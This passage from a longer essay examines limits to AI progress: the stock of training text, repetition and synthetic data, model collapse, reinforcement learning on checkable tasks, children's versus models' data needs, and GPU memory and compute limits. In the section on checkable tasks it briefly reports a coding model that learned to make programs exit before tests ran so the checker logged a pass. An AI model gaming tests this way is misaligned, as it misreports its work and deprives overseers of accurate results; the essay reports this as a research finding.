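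Both dates depend on figures that companies publish, and the companies with the strongest models mostly don't publish them. Epoch AI lists a much larger number, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but doesn't explain it. The model uses about 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token, and multiplying that by six and then by 150 trillion gives roughly the computing power listed in the same row. Epoch AI may therefore have calculated the number of tokens from the computing power. The text above the list still describes the largest training sets as tens of trillions of words.

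Even a published total doesn't show how much of the text people wrote. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation for 41 releases of downloadable models. Developers had disclosed the size of the training data for 37 of them, but its breakdown by subject for only three and by language for only two. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) notes that Alibaba has not disclosed even the size of Qwen3.8's training data.

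Where developers do describe their training data, synthetic data is prominent. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training set of 8.2 trillion tokens that includes new material generated by stronger open models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a family of open models, lists about 21.6 terabytes of data. Only a quarter of this is web and question-answering text, and most of the rest is worked reasoning, planning, games and rewritten text. Token counts aren't fully comparable, because models split text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens and estimates that the same material would come to more than 15 trillion if split the way other models do it.

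The training sets that developers disclosed in 2024 had at most 18 trillion tokens, about a sixteenth of Epoch AI's estimate of usable text. This suggests that usable text had not run out by then, although TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'* quotes Elon Musk saying that this "happened basically last year", meaning 2024. He could be right about the best text, such as textbooks and good journalism, which is much scarcer. Training sets have grown slowly since Qwen3, which may be because the best text has run out or because developers have found better uses for their computing power than training on more web pages.

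### What twenty times as much text is worth

The scaling law gives a rough idea of how much a model would gain from the remaining text. In the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, a limited training set adds B/D^b to the loss, where D is the number of tokens. They estimated B at 410.7 and b at 0.28. The corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues puts B at 2,085 and b at 0.366. The table gives the size of this term for Chinchilla's training set, for Llama 3's and for the entire stock:

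| Fit | 1.4 trillion tokens | 15 trillion | 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.163 | 0.084 | 0.036 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.075 | 0.032 | 0.011 |

Measured by loss, running out of text has a surprisingly small effect on a model. Going from 15 trillion tokens to 300 trillion lowers the loss by 0.048 on the original fit and by 0.021 on the corrected one. Because the loss is in natural logarithms, a fall of 0.048 multiplies the probability of the right token by e^0.048, so the model would give the right token about 5% more probability on average, or 2% on the corrected fit. Unlimited text would add another 4% or 1%, respectively.

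These figures need a lot of caution. An exponent of 0.285 instead of 0.28 would reduce 0.084 to 0.072, so even rounding matters. Hoffmann and colleagues used at most 500 billion tokens in the runs they fitted, so the estimate for 300 trillion extrapolates to 600 times as much data. The loss is also an average over all text, and proofs are a small part of what people write, so a model could get much better at predicting the steps of proofs without the average changing noticeably.

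Models could also improve for a while without more text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if the supply of text stopped growing at 300 trillion tokens, developers could keep adding parameters and gain as much as they would from about a hundred times more computing power in a balanced training run. After that, the loss would level off.

### Reading the same text again

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repetition in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion tokens of fresh text and another on 44 billion tokens repeated four times. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher. From about 400 such runs, they fitted a formula for how much fresh text a repeated text is worth:

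worth = 1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−r/15.4))

Here r is the number of repeats after the first reading, and a worth of 1 means one reading of fresh text.

| Times the model reads the text | Worth in fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| 100 | 16.4 |

Training a model on the same text four times is almost as good as training it once on four times as much text. After about 40 passes, further repetition adds practically nothing, and no number of passes can make a text more useful than one 16.4 times as long.

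How evenly developers repeat the text also matters. Danny Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) repeated 0.1% of a training set a hundred times and left the rest unrepeated, so the repeated passages made up a tenth of what the model read. Yet a model with 800 million parameters did no better than a model half its size, apparently because it used up capacity memorising those passages.

Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes repetition, so repeating text can't add much to its forecast. A developer who trained a model on all of it 40 times could stretch the stock further than Epoch AI assumed, but each extra pass would use as much computing power as the first and teach the model less than the one before.

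### Synthetic data and model collapse

Machine-written text is plentiful. OpenAI's models alone were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. But a model that learns from such text also learns the earlier model's mistakes. Andrew Duncan of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted by TRT World, warned of "model collapse" if developers rely too heavily on synthetic data.

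The term "model collapse" comes from experiments by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, which *Nature* published in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new training set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Without any of the original articles, the models' perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28. (A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.) The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in every generation, performance declined only slightly.

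Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't delete their old data each time they produce more. They trained small models on children's stories and found that the loss rose with every generation when each generation's stories replaced the last, but stayed level or fell when they added the new stories to the old ones.

Errors accumulate when each program learns only from the previous one's output. Suppose a program estimates people's average height from 100 measurements, and heights typically vary by 10 centimetres. Its estimate will typically be wrong by 1 centimetre. The program then generates 100 heights that vary by the same amount around its estimate, and a second program learns only from those, which adds another typical error of 1 centimetre. If each later program does the same, the errors are independent, so the typical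 total error grows with the square root of the number of generations and reaches 10 centimetres after 100.

Now suppose every program keeps all the earlier heights, real and invented. The second program's new heights are half of its data, so its new error counts for half as much. The third program's new error counts for a third, and so on. The squares of these fractions add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which never exceeds 1.65, so the typical error never goes above 1.3 centimetres. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same bound for linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data.

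Keeping the real data prevents errors from growing without limit, but it doesn't make synthetic data as good as real data. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues analysed a mixture in which a fixed share of the data is synthetic and slightly wrong. Even if that share is only 1%, collecting more of the same mixture eventually stops helping, because the error never averages out. The result applies to synthetic data that nobody has filtered or corrected.

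Developers filter model-generated text, and they often use models to rewrite human text instead of inventing new text. Moonshot, a Chinese company, compared three ways of teaching facts in its 2025 report on the model Kimi K2. A model trained ten times on the original passages answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly. One trained ten times on a single rewritten version got 27.4%, and one trained once on each of ten different rewritings got 28.9%. The rewritings contained no new facts, but they made the facts easier to learn. Rewriting improves on repetition, but it still depends on people having written down the facts.

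### Images, video and private messages

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the images on the web are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens of text and the video to 1,350 trillion, counting 30 tokens for each image or second of video. Adding these to the 510 trillion tokens of unfiltered text would give about four times as much data as the text alone. If demand grows 2.4 times a year, it would catch up with that increase in only about 20 months.

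It is also unclear how much a model can learn about writing or mathematics from video. Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023) trained over 250 models on seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech and code. Smaller models trained on a mix of data often did worse than specialised models, because the different kinds of data competed for space. But a model with 30 billion parameters trained on both speech and text did better than separate models trained on each. This suggests that other media can help if the model is large enough, but the experiment measured prediction error and doesn't show that video can replace good text.

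Using private text would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. Posts on closed platforms such as Facebook and messages in apps such as WhatsApp each come to roughly 1,000 trillion tokens, but using them would seriously breach privacy, and no single company has access to them all. Paying ten million people to type 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion new words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

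### Tasks with answers a program can check

A model can also learn from its own attempts at problems if something reliable tells it which attempts were right. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one, and in programming it can run the code. The report on DeepSeek's R1 (2025) describes a version called R1-Zero, which learned this way without any human examples of reasoning:

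1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, mainly for being correct.
3. Training makes the tokens in the better-than-average answers more probable and those in the others less probable.

Its accuracy on a difficult American school mathematics competition, with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training on more web text has not been shown to produce a similar gain so quickly. Programs can also supply some of the problems. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) learned from 100 million computer-generated theorems and proofs. Paired with a program that deduces consequences, it solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best earlier system had solved 10.

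Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) questioned how much models learn from such training. They gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after the training, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models matched or beat them with a few hundred. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so training that raises 2% to 50% may only make the model use an existing ability more often, though for most purposes that is still a huge improvement. Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) then trained a model for much longer on a wider range of problems, and it solved some that the original model never solved, however many attempts it was given.

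The method fails where nobody can write a good checker. A program can't tell whether a biography is fair or whether a business plan will work. A bad checker can be worse than none, because the model learns whatever earns the reward. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a model they were training to write code learned to make programs quit before the tests ran, which the checker recorded as a pass. Each attempt also uses computing power, and a long attempt may yield only a single verdict of right or wrong. Researchers don't yet know how far skill in mathematics and programming carries over to work that nobody can check automatically.

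### Whether a model can surpass the people it learns from

A different argument, which applies however much text there is, is that a language model could never do better than people because it learns to predict what they write. Even if this were true, a model as good as the best authors on every subject would be at human level by most definitions. The argument implies a limit below human level only if imitation produces average work or poor copies of good work.

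Predicting text can be harder than writing it. A writer can multiply 79 by 83 and write "6,557 is the product of 79 and 83", but predicting the end of that sentence requires factoring 6,557, which takes longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in *GPTs are Predictors not Imitators* (2023), adding that scientific papers report results that their authors got by observing the world but that a reader has to predict by thinking. So the training task keeps rewarding improvement after a model matches the ability of the people who wrote the text. Training may not produce such abilities, and it won't for large enough numbers, because no known method can factor them in a practical amount of time.

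A model can also outperform the people it learns from by leaving out their mistakes. Suppose that in some chess position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise chooses among four bad moves, each 15% of the time. A model that learns these proportions and always plays the most common move will be right every time. If 60% of the players instead chose the same bad move, the model would always play that move. Edwin Zhang and colleagues tested this approach in *Transcendence* (2024) by training models on games between players of limited strength. When the players' ratings went no higher than 1,000, the model played at about 1,500 if it always chose the most probable move, which is roughly the difference between a beginner and a decent club player. A model that learned from players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attributed to a lack of variety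 in the stronger players' games.

Developers no longer rely on imitation alone. DeepMind's AlphaGo (2016) first learned to predict the moves of strong human Go players, then played against earlier versions of itself and learned from the results. After this self-play, it won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only on human moves. Some language models likewise learn first from text and then from tasks whose answers can be checked.

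Facts about the world that nobody has recorded are a stricter limit. Villalobos and colleagues think that models will probably have to learn from real-world experiments eventually to surpass human knowledge. Before then, there may be a good deal left to find in what people have already written. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical papers described what fish oil does to the blood, and that another group, which hardly ever cited the first, described the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. He suggested fish oil as a treatment without doing any experiments himself. Researchers still had to run a trial with patients to find out whether it helped.

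## How much data a child needs and how much a model needs

Developers of language models may be running short of text, but children learn to talk without reading any. Some critics conclude that the models learn too slowly for any amount of data to bring them to human level. Human level here means using a language, recognising everyday objects and picking up practical skills such as driving as well as an ordinary person does.

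### Words heard and words read

A child learning English hears about 10 million words a year, according to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023). *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives a total of about 100 million by age 13, with a range of 50 to 200 million. For a person of college age, *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of 350 million. The table sets these beside three models, counting a token as three quarters of a word:

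| Learner | Words |
|---|---|
| Child, in one year | 10 million |
| Child, by age 13 | 100 million |
| Person of college age | 350 million |
| BERT (2018) | 3.3 billion |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 25 trillion |

DeepSeek's model was therefore trained on about 250,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard. The estimates for children are rough, but no plausible correction would close the gap. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that even a child spoken to at 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would hear only 105 million words by her fourth birthday.

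The comparison is also unfair to the model because the model learned far more than the child did. It can discuss tax law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages. A better comparison looks at how much data it takes to learn the same skill. One widely used test, BLiMP, presents pairs of sentences such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and checks whether a model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. *Reading Without a Reader* reports 80.5% for Pythia-410m, a small model trained on about 230 billion words. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports 80.75% for the best entry in a competition that limited training data to about 100 million words.

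That is the same score from about 2,300 times less text. Pythia may have reached 80% well before the end of its training, and entrants in the competition could train on the same text several times. Even so, much of the gap on this test seems to come from ordinary training methods, which aren't designed to save data.

### LeCun's count of bytes

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 and now chairs a company called AMI Labs, turns the comparison round. He says that a child receives more data than a language model, once you count what she sees. He gave the calculation himself in 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, and the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức reports a later version with different figures. Both versions assume that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds:

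| | Text for a model | Sight for a child | Child's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 20 terabytes | 20 megabytes a second = 1,152 terabytes | 58 times |
| Later | 20 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 terabytes | 2 megabytes a second = 115 terabytes | 1.9 times |

The multiplication is right in both, though Kiến Thức rounds 115 down to "nearly 100". The main change is that the estimate of how much the optic nerves carry fell by a factor of ten. The lower rate is easier to defend because in 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated from recordings of guinea pigs' eyes that a human retina sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second, or 2.5 megabytes a second for two eyes. The estimate for text keeps changing too. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives LeCun's figure for all the text on the internet as about 100 terabytes,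 which would make the two totals nearly equal.

The child's lead over models in bytes of data has mostly gone, but LeCun's conclusion never depended much on the size of that lead. He thinks people learn most of what they know by watching the world and acting in it, and that language carries too little information to replace that experience. Fridman objected that language is already compressed. For example, the sentence "things fall when you let go of them" sums up many hours of video. LeCun replied that language only approximately describes the mental models people use when they build something or pick it up.

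*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses why developers can't simply train a model on video the way they train one on text. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the number of tokens is limited, but there are far too many possible next frames to do the same for video. Even a 10-by-10 grid of black or white dots has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, about 10³⁰, and most of the differences between them don't matter. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), summarizes each frame, leaving out unpredictable details such as the texture of a carpet, and predicts the next summary instead of the next frame.

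This argument is about one method. LeCun says in the same conversation that he has no doubt machines will eventually be as intelligent as people in every domain.

### Redundancy, blindness and inheritance

Bytes are a poor measure of how much a learner can learn. On LeCun's later figures, an hour spent looking at a blank wall counts as 7.2 gigabytes, as much as 12,000 novels. A commenter in *data and tokens a 30 year old human trains on* makes this point about a bedroom wall, and adds that most visual data never gets past the retina. LeCun's figures already allow for that loss, because he counts only what the optic nerve carries. They don't allow for the redundancy in a view of a blank wall, although some redundancy is useful. A learner can predict the hidden half of a chair from the visible half only because the two halves are related, and a screen of random dots teaches nothing because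 it has no redundancy.

People born blind complicate the calculation because they receive none of these 115 terabytes. *Language and Experience* (1985), by Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman, described blind children who learned to talk much as sighted children do and even used words such as "look" sensibly. When told to look up, one blind girl kept her head still and reached upwards with her hands. A child can therefore learn to talk without the visual data. This doesn't show that text would be enough, since blind children touch things, move around and hear people talk about what is happening.

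Newborns already prefer patterns arranged like a face, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. In the article, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggests that people may be better only at learning "the things that are relevant in the human world", not at learning in general. If so, comparing a child's 100 million words with a model's training data leaves out whatever evolution contributed over hundreds of millions of years.

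But evolution could pass on only a limited amount of information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes. The genome can't contain anything like a trained network, so a child must inherit mainly a good way of learning. Engineers looking for a similar starting point therefore know it can be compact.

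### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023 researchers have competed each year to train the best language model they can on a child's ration of words. The main track of this competition, the BabyLM challenge, allows 100 million words, and a smaller track allows 10 million. Since 2025 there has also been a limit on repetition, equivalent to ten readings of the full allowance. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, give these average scores on language tasks:

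| Words allowed | 2025 winner | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | Simple Diffusion, 58.4 | GPT-BERT, 63.0 |
| 10 million | AMLM-Hard-Decay, 58.3 | GPT-BERT, 57.3 |

GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. No entry beat it when trained on 100 million words. With 10 million, a model that concentrated on filling in the words that were hardest for it to predict beat it by one point. Ten times as much text made a bigger difference, raising GPT-BERT's score by 5.7 points.

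On BLiMP, some entries did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on trillions of tokens. Wilcox (2025) concluded from the first competition that a model can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized sample, though not yet in a way that resembles how people might learn them. So neural networks don't need billions of words to learn grammar, at least the grammar these tests cover.

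Other abilities lag behind, and every entry scored below people on GLUE, a set of tests that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another. Charpentier and colleagues mention a separate experiment in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when someone breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, for instance by giving an irrelevant answer. They also found that 100 million words were too few for a model to reliably learn how to pick up a new task from examples in its prompt. The circuits this requires seem to form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

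*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the 2026 competition's public ranking for the 10-million-word track as of 8 September. Their own model, which they developed with an automated research system, ranked first with a score of 42.25. The ranking isn't the official award, and the organisers now weight the tests differently, so the score can't be compared with those from 2025. The leading models scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP. On questions about physical common sense, they scored between 36% and 41%, and guessing would give 37.5%.

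LeCun would predict that last result, but the performance of larger models suggests that such knowledge can come from text. GPT-3, which learned only from text, scored over 80% on an earlier test of physical common sense where guessing gives 50%. Text seems to contain much of this knowledge, but so sparsely that a model has to read far more words than a child hears to learn it.

Adding images to training text hasn't helped so far. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), no entry that learned from both images and text beat the organisers' baselines. However, captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's experience at home, so this is weak evidence against LeCun's view.

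### Words from a child's head camera

Video from a camera on a child's head is much closer to what a child sees, but early results were discouraging. *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (2021) trained networks on about 1,300 hours of natural video and estimated that the methods of the time would need between a million and a billion years of it to recognise objects as well as people do. An extrapolation from 54 days to a million years is too large to take literally, but it suggested that more video alone wouldn't be enough.

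In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues set the more modest goal of teaching a model what some nouns refer to. Trained on 60 hours of video from one child, the model learned to match words with pictures, including pictures of objects it had never seen. Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* with 2,441 hours of video from 48 children, which is about as long as one child is awake in seven months.

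The model receives video frames, each paired with what someone was saying at the time. Training makes its internal representations of the words and the frame more alike when they occur together, and less alike when they don't. If a banana is often in view when someone says "banana", and usually absent otherwise, the word gradually becomes associated with bananas instead of with the table or the fridge.

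Frank and colleagues tested the model by giving it a word and four photographs to choose from, so guessing would score 25%. The best version scored 81.6%, but it used a vision network already trained on 1.7 billion photographs, mostly unlike anything in a baby's day. At one photograph a second, a child awake for 4,000 hours a year would need nearly 120 years to see them all. When the vision network was trained only on the children's own video, the model scored far lower, though still above 25%.

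The difficulty therefore lies more in learning to see than in connecting words to things. This fits LeCun's view that vision is a large and underrated part of what children learn, but it fits equally well with the view that children inherit some of their visual ability. Frank and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

They also found, using an automatic rating, that only about 10% of the utterances referred to something in the picture. A model trained on just those utterances scored 88.8%, better than one trained on everything. Any learner who can tell which remarks are about the scene in front of her, perhaps by following a parent's gaze, needs much less data.

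Children also didn't learn at a steady rate. By their first birthday, they had more hours of experience than the model but recognised few of the test words. In their second year, they learned new ones much faster than the model did as its data grew. Children may therefore acquire some of their efficiency, in which case comparing totals from birth hides how quickly they learn later.

### Spending computing power to save data

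Most research on training has tried to save computing power, because text was plentiful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how well a model could do with a fixed 200 million tokens if computing power were unlimited.

The usual methods soon failed. With too many passes over the text or too many parameters, the network began to memorise its training text, and its predictions on new text got worse. (The formula for repeated text given earlier has no such decline. Its authors had left most runs of this kind out of the fit.) Three changes helped:

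- Training pulled every parameter towards zero about 30 times harder than is normal, which makes memorising more difficult. The loss then fell steadily as the network grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.
- Several networks learned from the same text separately, and the researchers averaged their predictions. Each network picks up somewhat different patterns, so the average is better than any one of them. Three networks together beat the estimated limit for a single network of any size, and with better settings the limit for a very large group was 3.27.
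- The researchers then combined both methods, using many networks and making each of them larger.

The researchers estimated that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the combined method. Running eight networks and averaging their outputs takes a lot of computing power, but a single small network trained to reproduce their combined output kept 83% of the benefit. In a separate experiment on mathematical text, a group of networks did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion.

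A fivefold saving is small compared with a gap of thousands of times, and it depends on extrapolating from small networks to infinitely large ones. Still, these experiments changed the ceiling that the scaling law sets for a fixed amount of text without changing the text, so that ceiling depended partly on the training method.

### When slow learning keeps a machine below human level

An AI system's need for more data than a person is a limit only if nobody can supply the extra data. Waymo has supplied it for driving. A journalist writing in Transformer had to log 50 supervised hours to be eligible for a licence in Florida, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system has covered over 200 million miles on real roads, more than 130,000 times as far, and billions more in simulation. These figures measure how far the system has driven, not how far it needed to drive.

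But Waymo can copy what the system has learned into every car, while every new human driver has to start again. If it ran 100,000 cars, 200 million miles would come to 2,000 for each, not much more than for the learner in Florida. Slow learning made Waymo's system expensive to develop, but it doesn't limit how well the finished system drives. In Waymo's own comparisons, its cars have had fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers on similar roads. LeCun, who often points out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours, says that current self-driving cars "cheat", according to Columbia Engineering. That would be a good reason to deny that they are human-like, but not a reason for passengers to consider them less safe.

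A linguist who spends a year with the last three speakers of a language, all elderly, might hear a few million words and learn to hold a conversation, even if the language has no written records. If a model needed 100 million words to do as well, it would never get them. The speakers couldn't talk fast enough, copying the model wouldn't produce more of their speech, and text the model made up would only repeat its guesses. Its lack of sample efficiency would keep it below human level at learning this language for good, unless someone found a better way for it to learn.

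A model already trained on other languages might not need 100 million words to learn a new one, because it wouldn't be starting from nothing. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 had learned to translate from English into Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, from a grammar book, a word list and about 400 example sentences in its context window. It did about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Trillions of words in other languages had presumably taught it how languages tend to work, much as a linguist's education does. But the linguist who wrote the grammar book had to learn Kalamang from its speakers, and the experiment didn't test whether Gemini could do that.

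## Chips, energy and the physical limits of computation

Developers can make up for a shortage of text by using more computing power, but only while they can get more computing power. Tim Dettmers, who studies efficient deep learning at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks physical limits will soon stop them. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025), published that December, he gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years". A week later Dan Fu, who leads a low-level software team at the cloud company Together AI, replied that developers were leaving most of their computing power unused. Both were talking about GPUs, the highly parallel chips that train and run most models.

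Dettmers and Fu mean different things by "human level", so they could agree about chips and still disagree about AGI. Dettmers says that AGI must be able to do everything people do, including physical work, and complains that most definitions leave this out. Fu is more interested in whether systems are generally useful, for example in helping engineers write GPU software.

### Why moving data limits a chip

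Dettmers' argument starts from the distance between where a chip stores numbers and where it multiplies them. Smaller transistors make multiplication more efficient, but a large memory takes up space, so most of it has to be far from the circuits that do the arithmetic. He says a manufacturer could easily build a chip with enormous arithmetic power, but its memory couldn't supply numbers fast enough to use that power.

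The costs are very uneven. In figures that the Stanford computer scientist John Hennessy presents in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, fetching data from memory outside the chip takes 350 to 700 times as much energy as multiplying two 32-bit numbers. Dettmers (2023), in *Which GPU(s) to Get for Deep Learning*, worked out the time for a GPU to multiply two small tables of numbers, measured in ticks of its clock:

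| Step | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Fetch the numbers from main memory | 200 |
| Move them to the multiplying circuits | 34 |
| Multiply | 1 |

Infinitely fast multiplication would save one cycle out of 235. Real programs spend less time waiting for data because they fetch the next numbers while working on the current ones and use each number many times once it arrives. But Dettmers found that the multiplying circuits still did useful work only 45–65% of the time in training runs the size of GPT-3's.

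Arithmetic has also improved faster than memory. These are approximate figures for two of Nvidia's leading chips:

| | V100 (2017) | B200 (2024) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 125 trillion | 2,250 trillion | 18 times |
| Data read from memory per second | 0.9 terabytes | 8 terabytes | 9 times |
| Power | 300 watts | 1,000 watts | 3.3 times |
| Price | $10,000 | $30,000–40,000 | 3–4 times |

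Both the rate at which data flows and the delay before it starts to arrive are part of the problem. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, the delay has not improved at all.

### Whether chips stopped improving in 2018

Dettmers claims that GPUs' performance per cost peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features manufacturers could add only once. He lists 16-bit numbers, circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He is clearly right that shorter numbers can't keep helping forever, because going from 32 bits to 4 halves the length three times, and two more halvings leave a single bit.

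However, the V100 already had 16-bit arithmetic, the special circuits and the faster memory in 2017. The table compares 16-bit arithmetic on both chips, so it also leaves out the gains from 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Per dollar, the B200 still does 4.5 to 6 times as much arithmetic and reads two to three times as much data. Epoch AI's estimate of the trend for GPUs from 2006 to 2021, a doubling every 2.5 years, would have given about a sevenfold increase. Performance per dollar has therefore kept rising since 2018, though more slowly for memory, which often limits a chip's performance.

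Other evidence partly supports him. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) notes that better GPUs have generally cost more and used more energy, unlike ordinary processors in the late 20th century. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* uses a model based on 1,948 GPUs to predict that progress will stop between about 2027 and 2035, when transistors can shrink no further. The predicted limit is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ operations a second for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the B200 already performs about 0.8 × 10¹⁴. But the B200's special circuits perform over 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so a limit on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic need not apply to the arithmetic that AI uses.

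### Fu on unused hardware

Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises Fu's reply. His main evidence is utilisation, the share of a chip's maximum arithmetic that goes into calculations the model needs. He puts it at only about 20% in large training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, and often below 10% when a finished model is running. He also points out that the models of late 2025 were trained on older hardware, so they did not yet reflect what could be achieved with clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs.

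The B200 does 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast as 16-bit, so 100,000 of them running for 100 days could do this much:

| Number format | Utilisation | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 20% | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 16-bit | 40% | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| 4-bit | 40% | 3 × 10²⁷ |

That is an eightfold gain with the same chips, close to the tenfold gain Fu expects. This estimate assumes that training works as well with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and that memory can keep up with the faster arithmetic.

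But even well-written software can have low utilisation, because the chip has to wait for data from memory. To produce one token for one user, a chip reads each two-byte parameter and does two operations with it, or one operation per byte. The B200 can do about 280 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so its utilisation can't exceed 0.4%. If 100 conversations share each reading, the limit rises to about 36%, though reading each conversation's stored keys and values lowers it. Much of the computing capacity that Fu wants to use is therefore idle because of slow memory access, the reason Dettmers gives.

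SemiAnalysis calculated that, in one case, the B200's memory was fast enough to give each user up to 3,047 tokens a second, but reported that GPUs fall far short of that. Most of the lost time went on starting and coordinating many small programs, and better software can reduce that time.

Designing chips, racks and software together also helps. NVIDIA claims that its GB300 system, which links 72 GPUs, produces up to 50 times as many tokens per megawatt as the Hopper generation from 2022. That figure is a seller's best case, and Patel and Nishball (2025) warned in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that such comparisons are "not as simple as Nvidia would have you believe". Dettmers accepts that improvements to whole racks matter, but expects them to run out in 2026 or 2027.

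Fu's reply answers the claim that hardware gains are nearly over well, but it doesn't show that they can continue indefinitely. Utilisation can't go above 100%, so a training run at 20% can gain at most a factor of five from raising it.

### The forecast in late 2026

Dettmers wrote that further scaling would become physically infeasible. The second year of his forecast runs until December 2027, so it is too early for a final verdict, but data centre construction shows no sign of this so far. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and forecasts that 50 gigawatts will be added in 2027 alone. Models have also improved, for example at finding passages in very long texts.

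Better models are weak evidence about scaling, however, because the improvement may come from better training methods. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, recalls that OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 after a very large and difficult training run, announced its withdrawal two months later and shut it down in July. If progress doesn't depend on ever larger training runs, Dettmers could be right that larger runs bring shrinking benefits but wrong that this will stop AI from improving.

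He has made a similar forecast before. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"*, a post from 2021, quotes him as saying that "all these physical boundaries will be hit within a couple of years", with perhaps a hundredfold gain still to come. The computing power used for the largest training runs has since grown more than a thousandfold, partly because companies bought more chips, which they can do even if each chip is limited.

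A bigger weakness is that Dettmers never estimates how much computing power a human-level system would need. He argues that steady progress requires exponentially growing resources, which fits the scaling laws reasonably well. But this keeps machines below human level only if reaching that level takes more resources than remain available.

For physical work, Dettmers gives a different reason, which is that data from the physical world costs too much to collect. This could delay robots for a long time, but it isn't a limit on chips, and Waymo could afford the data it needed for driving. Dettmers adds that many unsolved problems in robotics, such as stitching sleeves to T-shirts, aren't worth solving. That may be true, but a machine might still be able to do a job even if using it for that job wouldn't be profitable.

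Dettmers and Fu are closer on what AI can already do. According to The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), they agreed in a debate that usefulness and wide adoption matter most. In January 2026, Dettmers advised people to use AI agents or be left behind. He also said that an AI model had produced more than 95% of the text of "Why AGI Will Not Happen", mostly from his dictation.

### Landauer's bound

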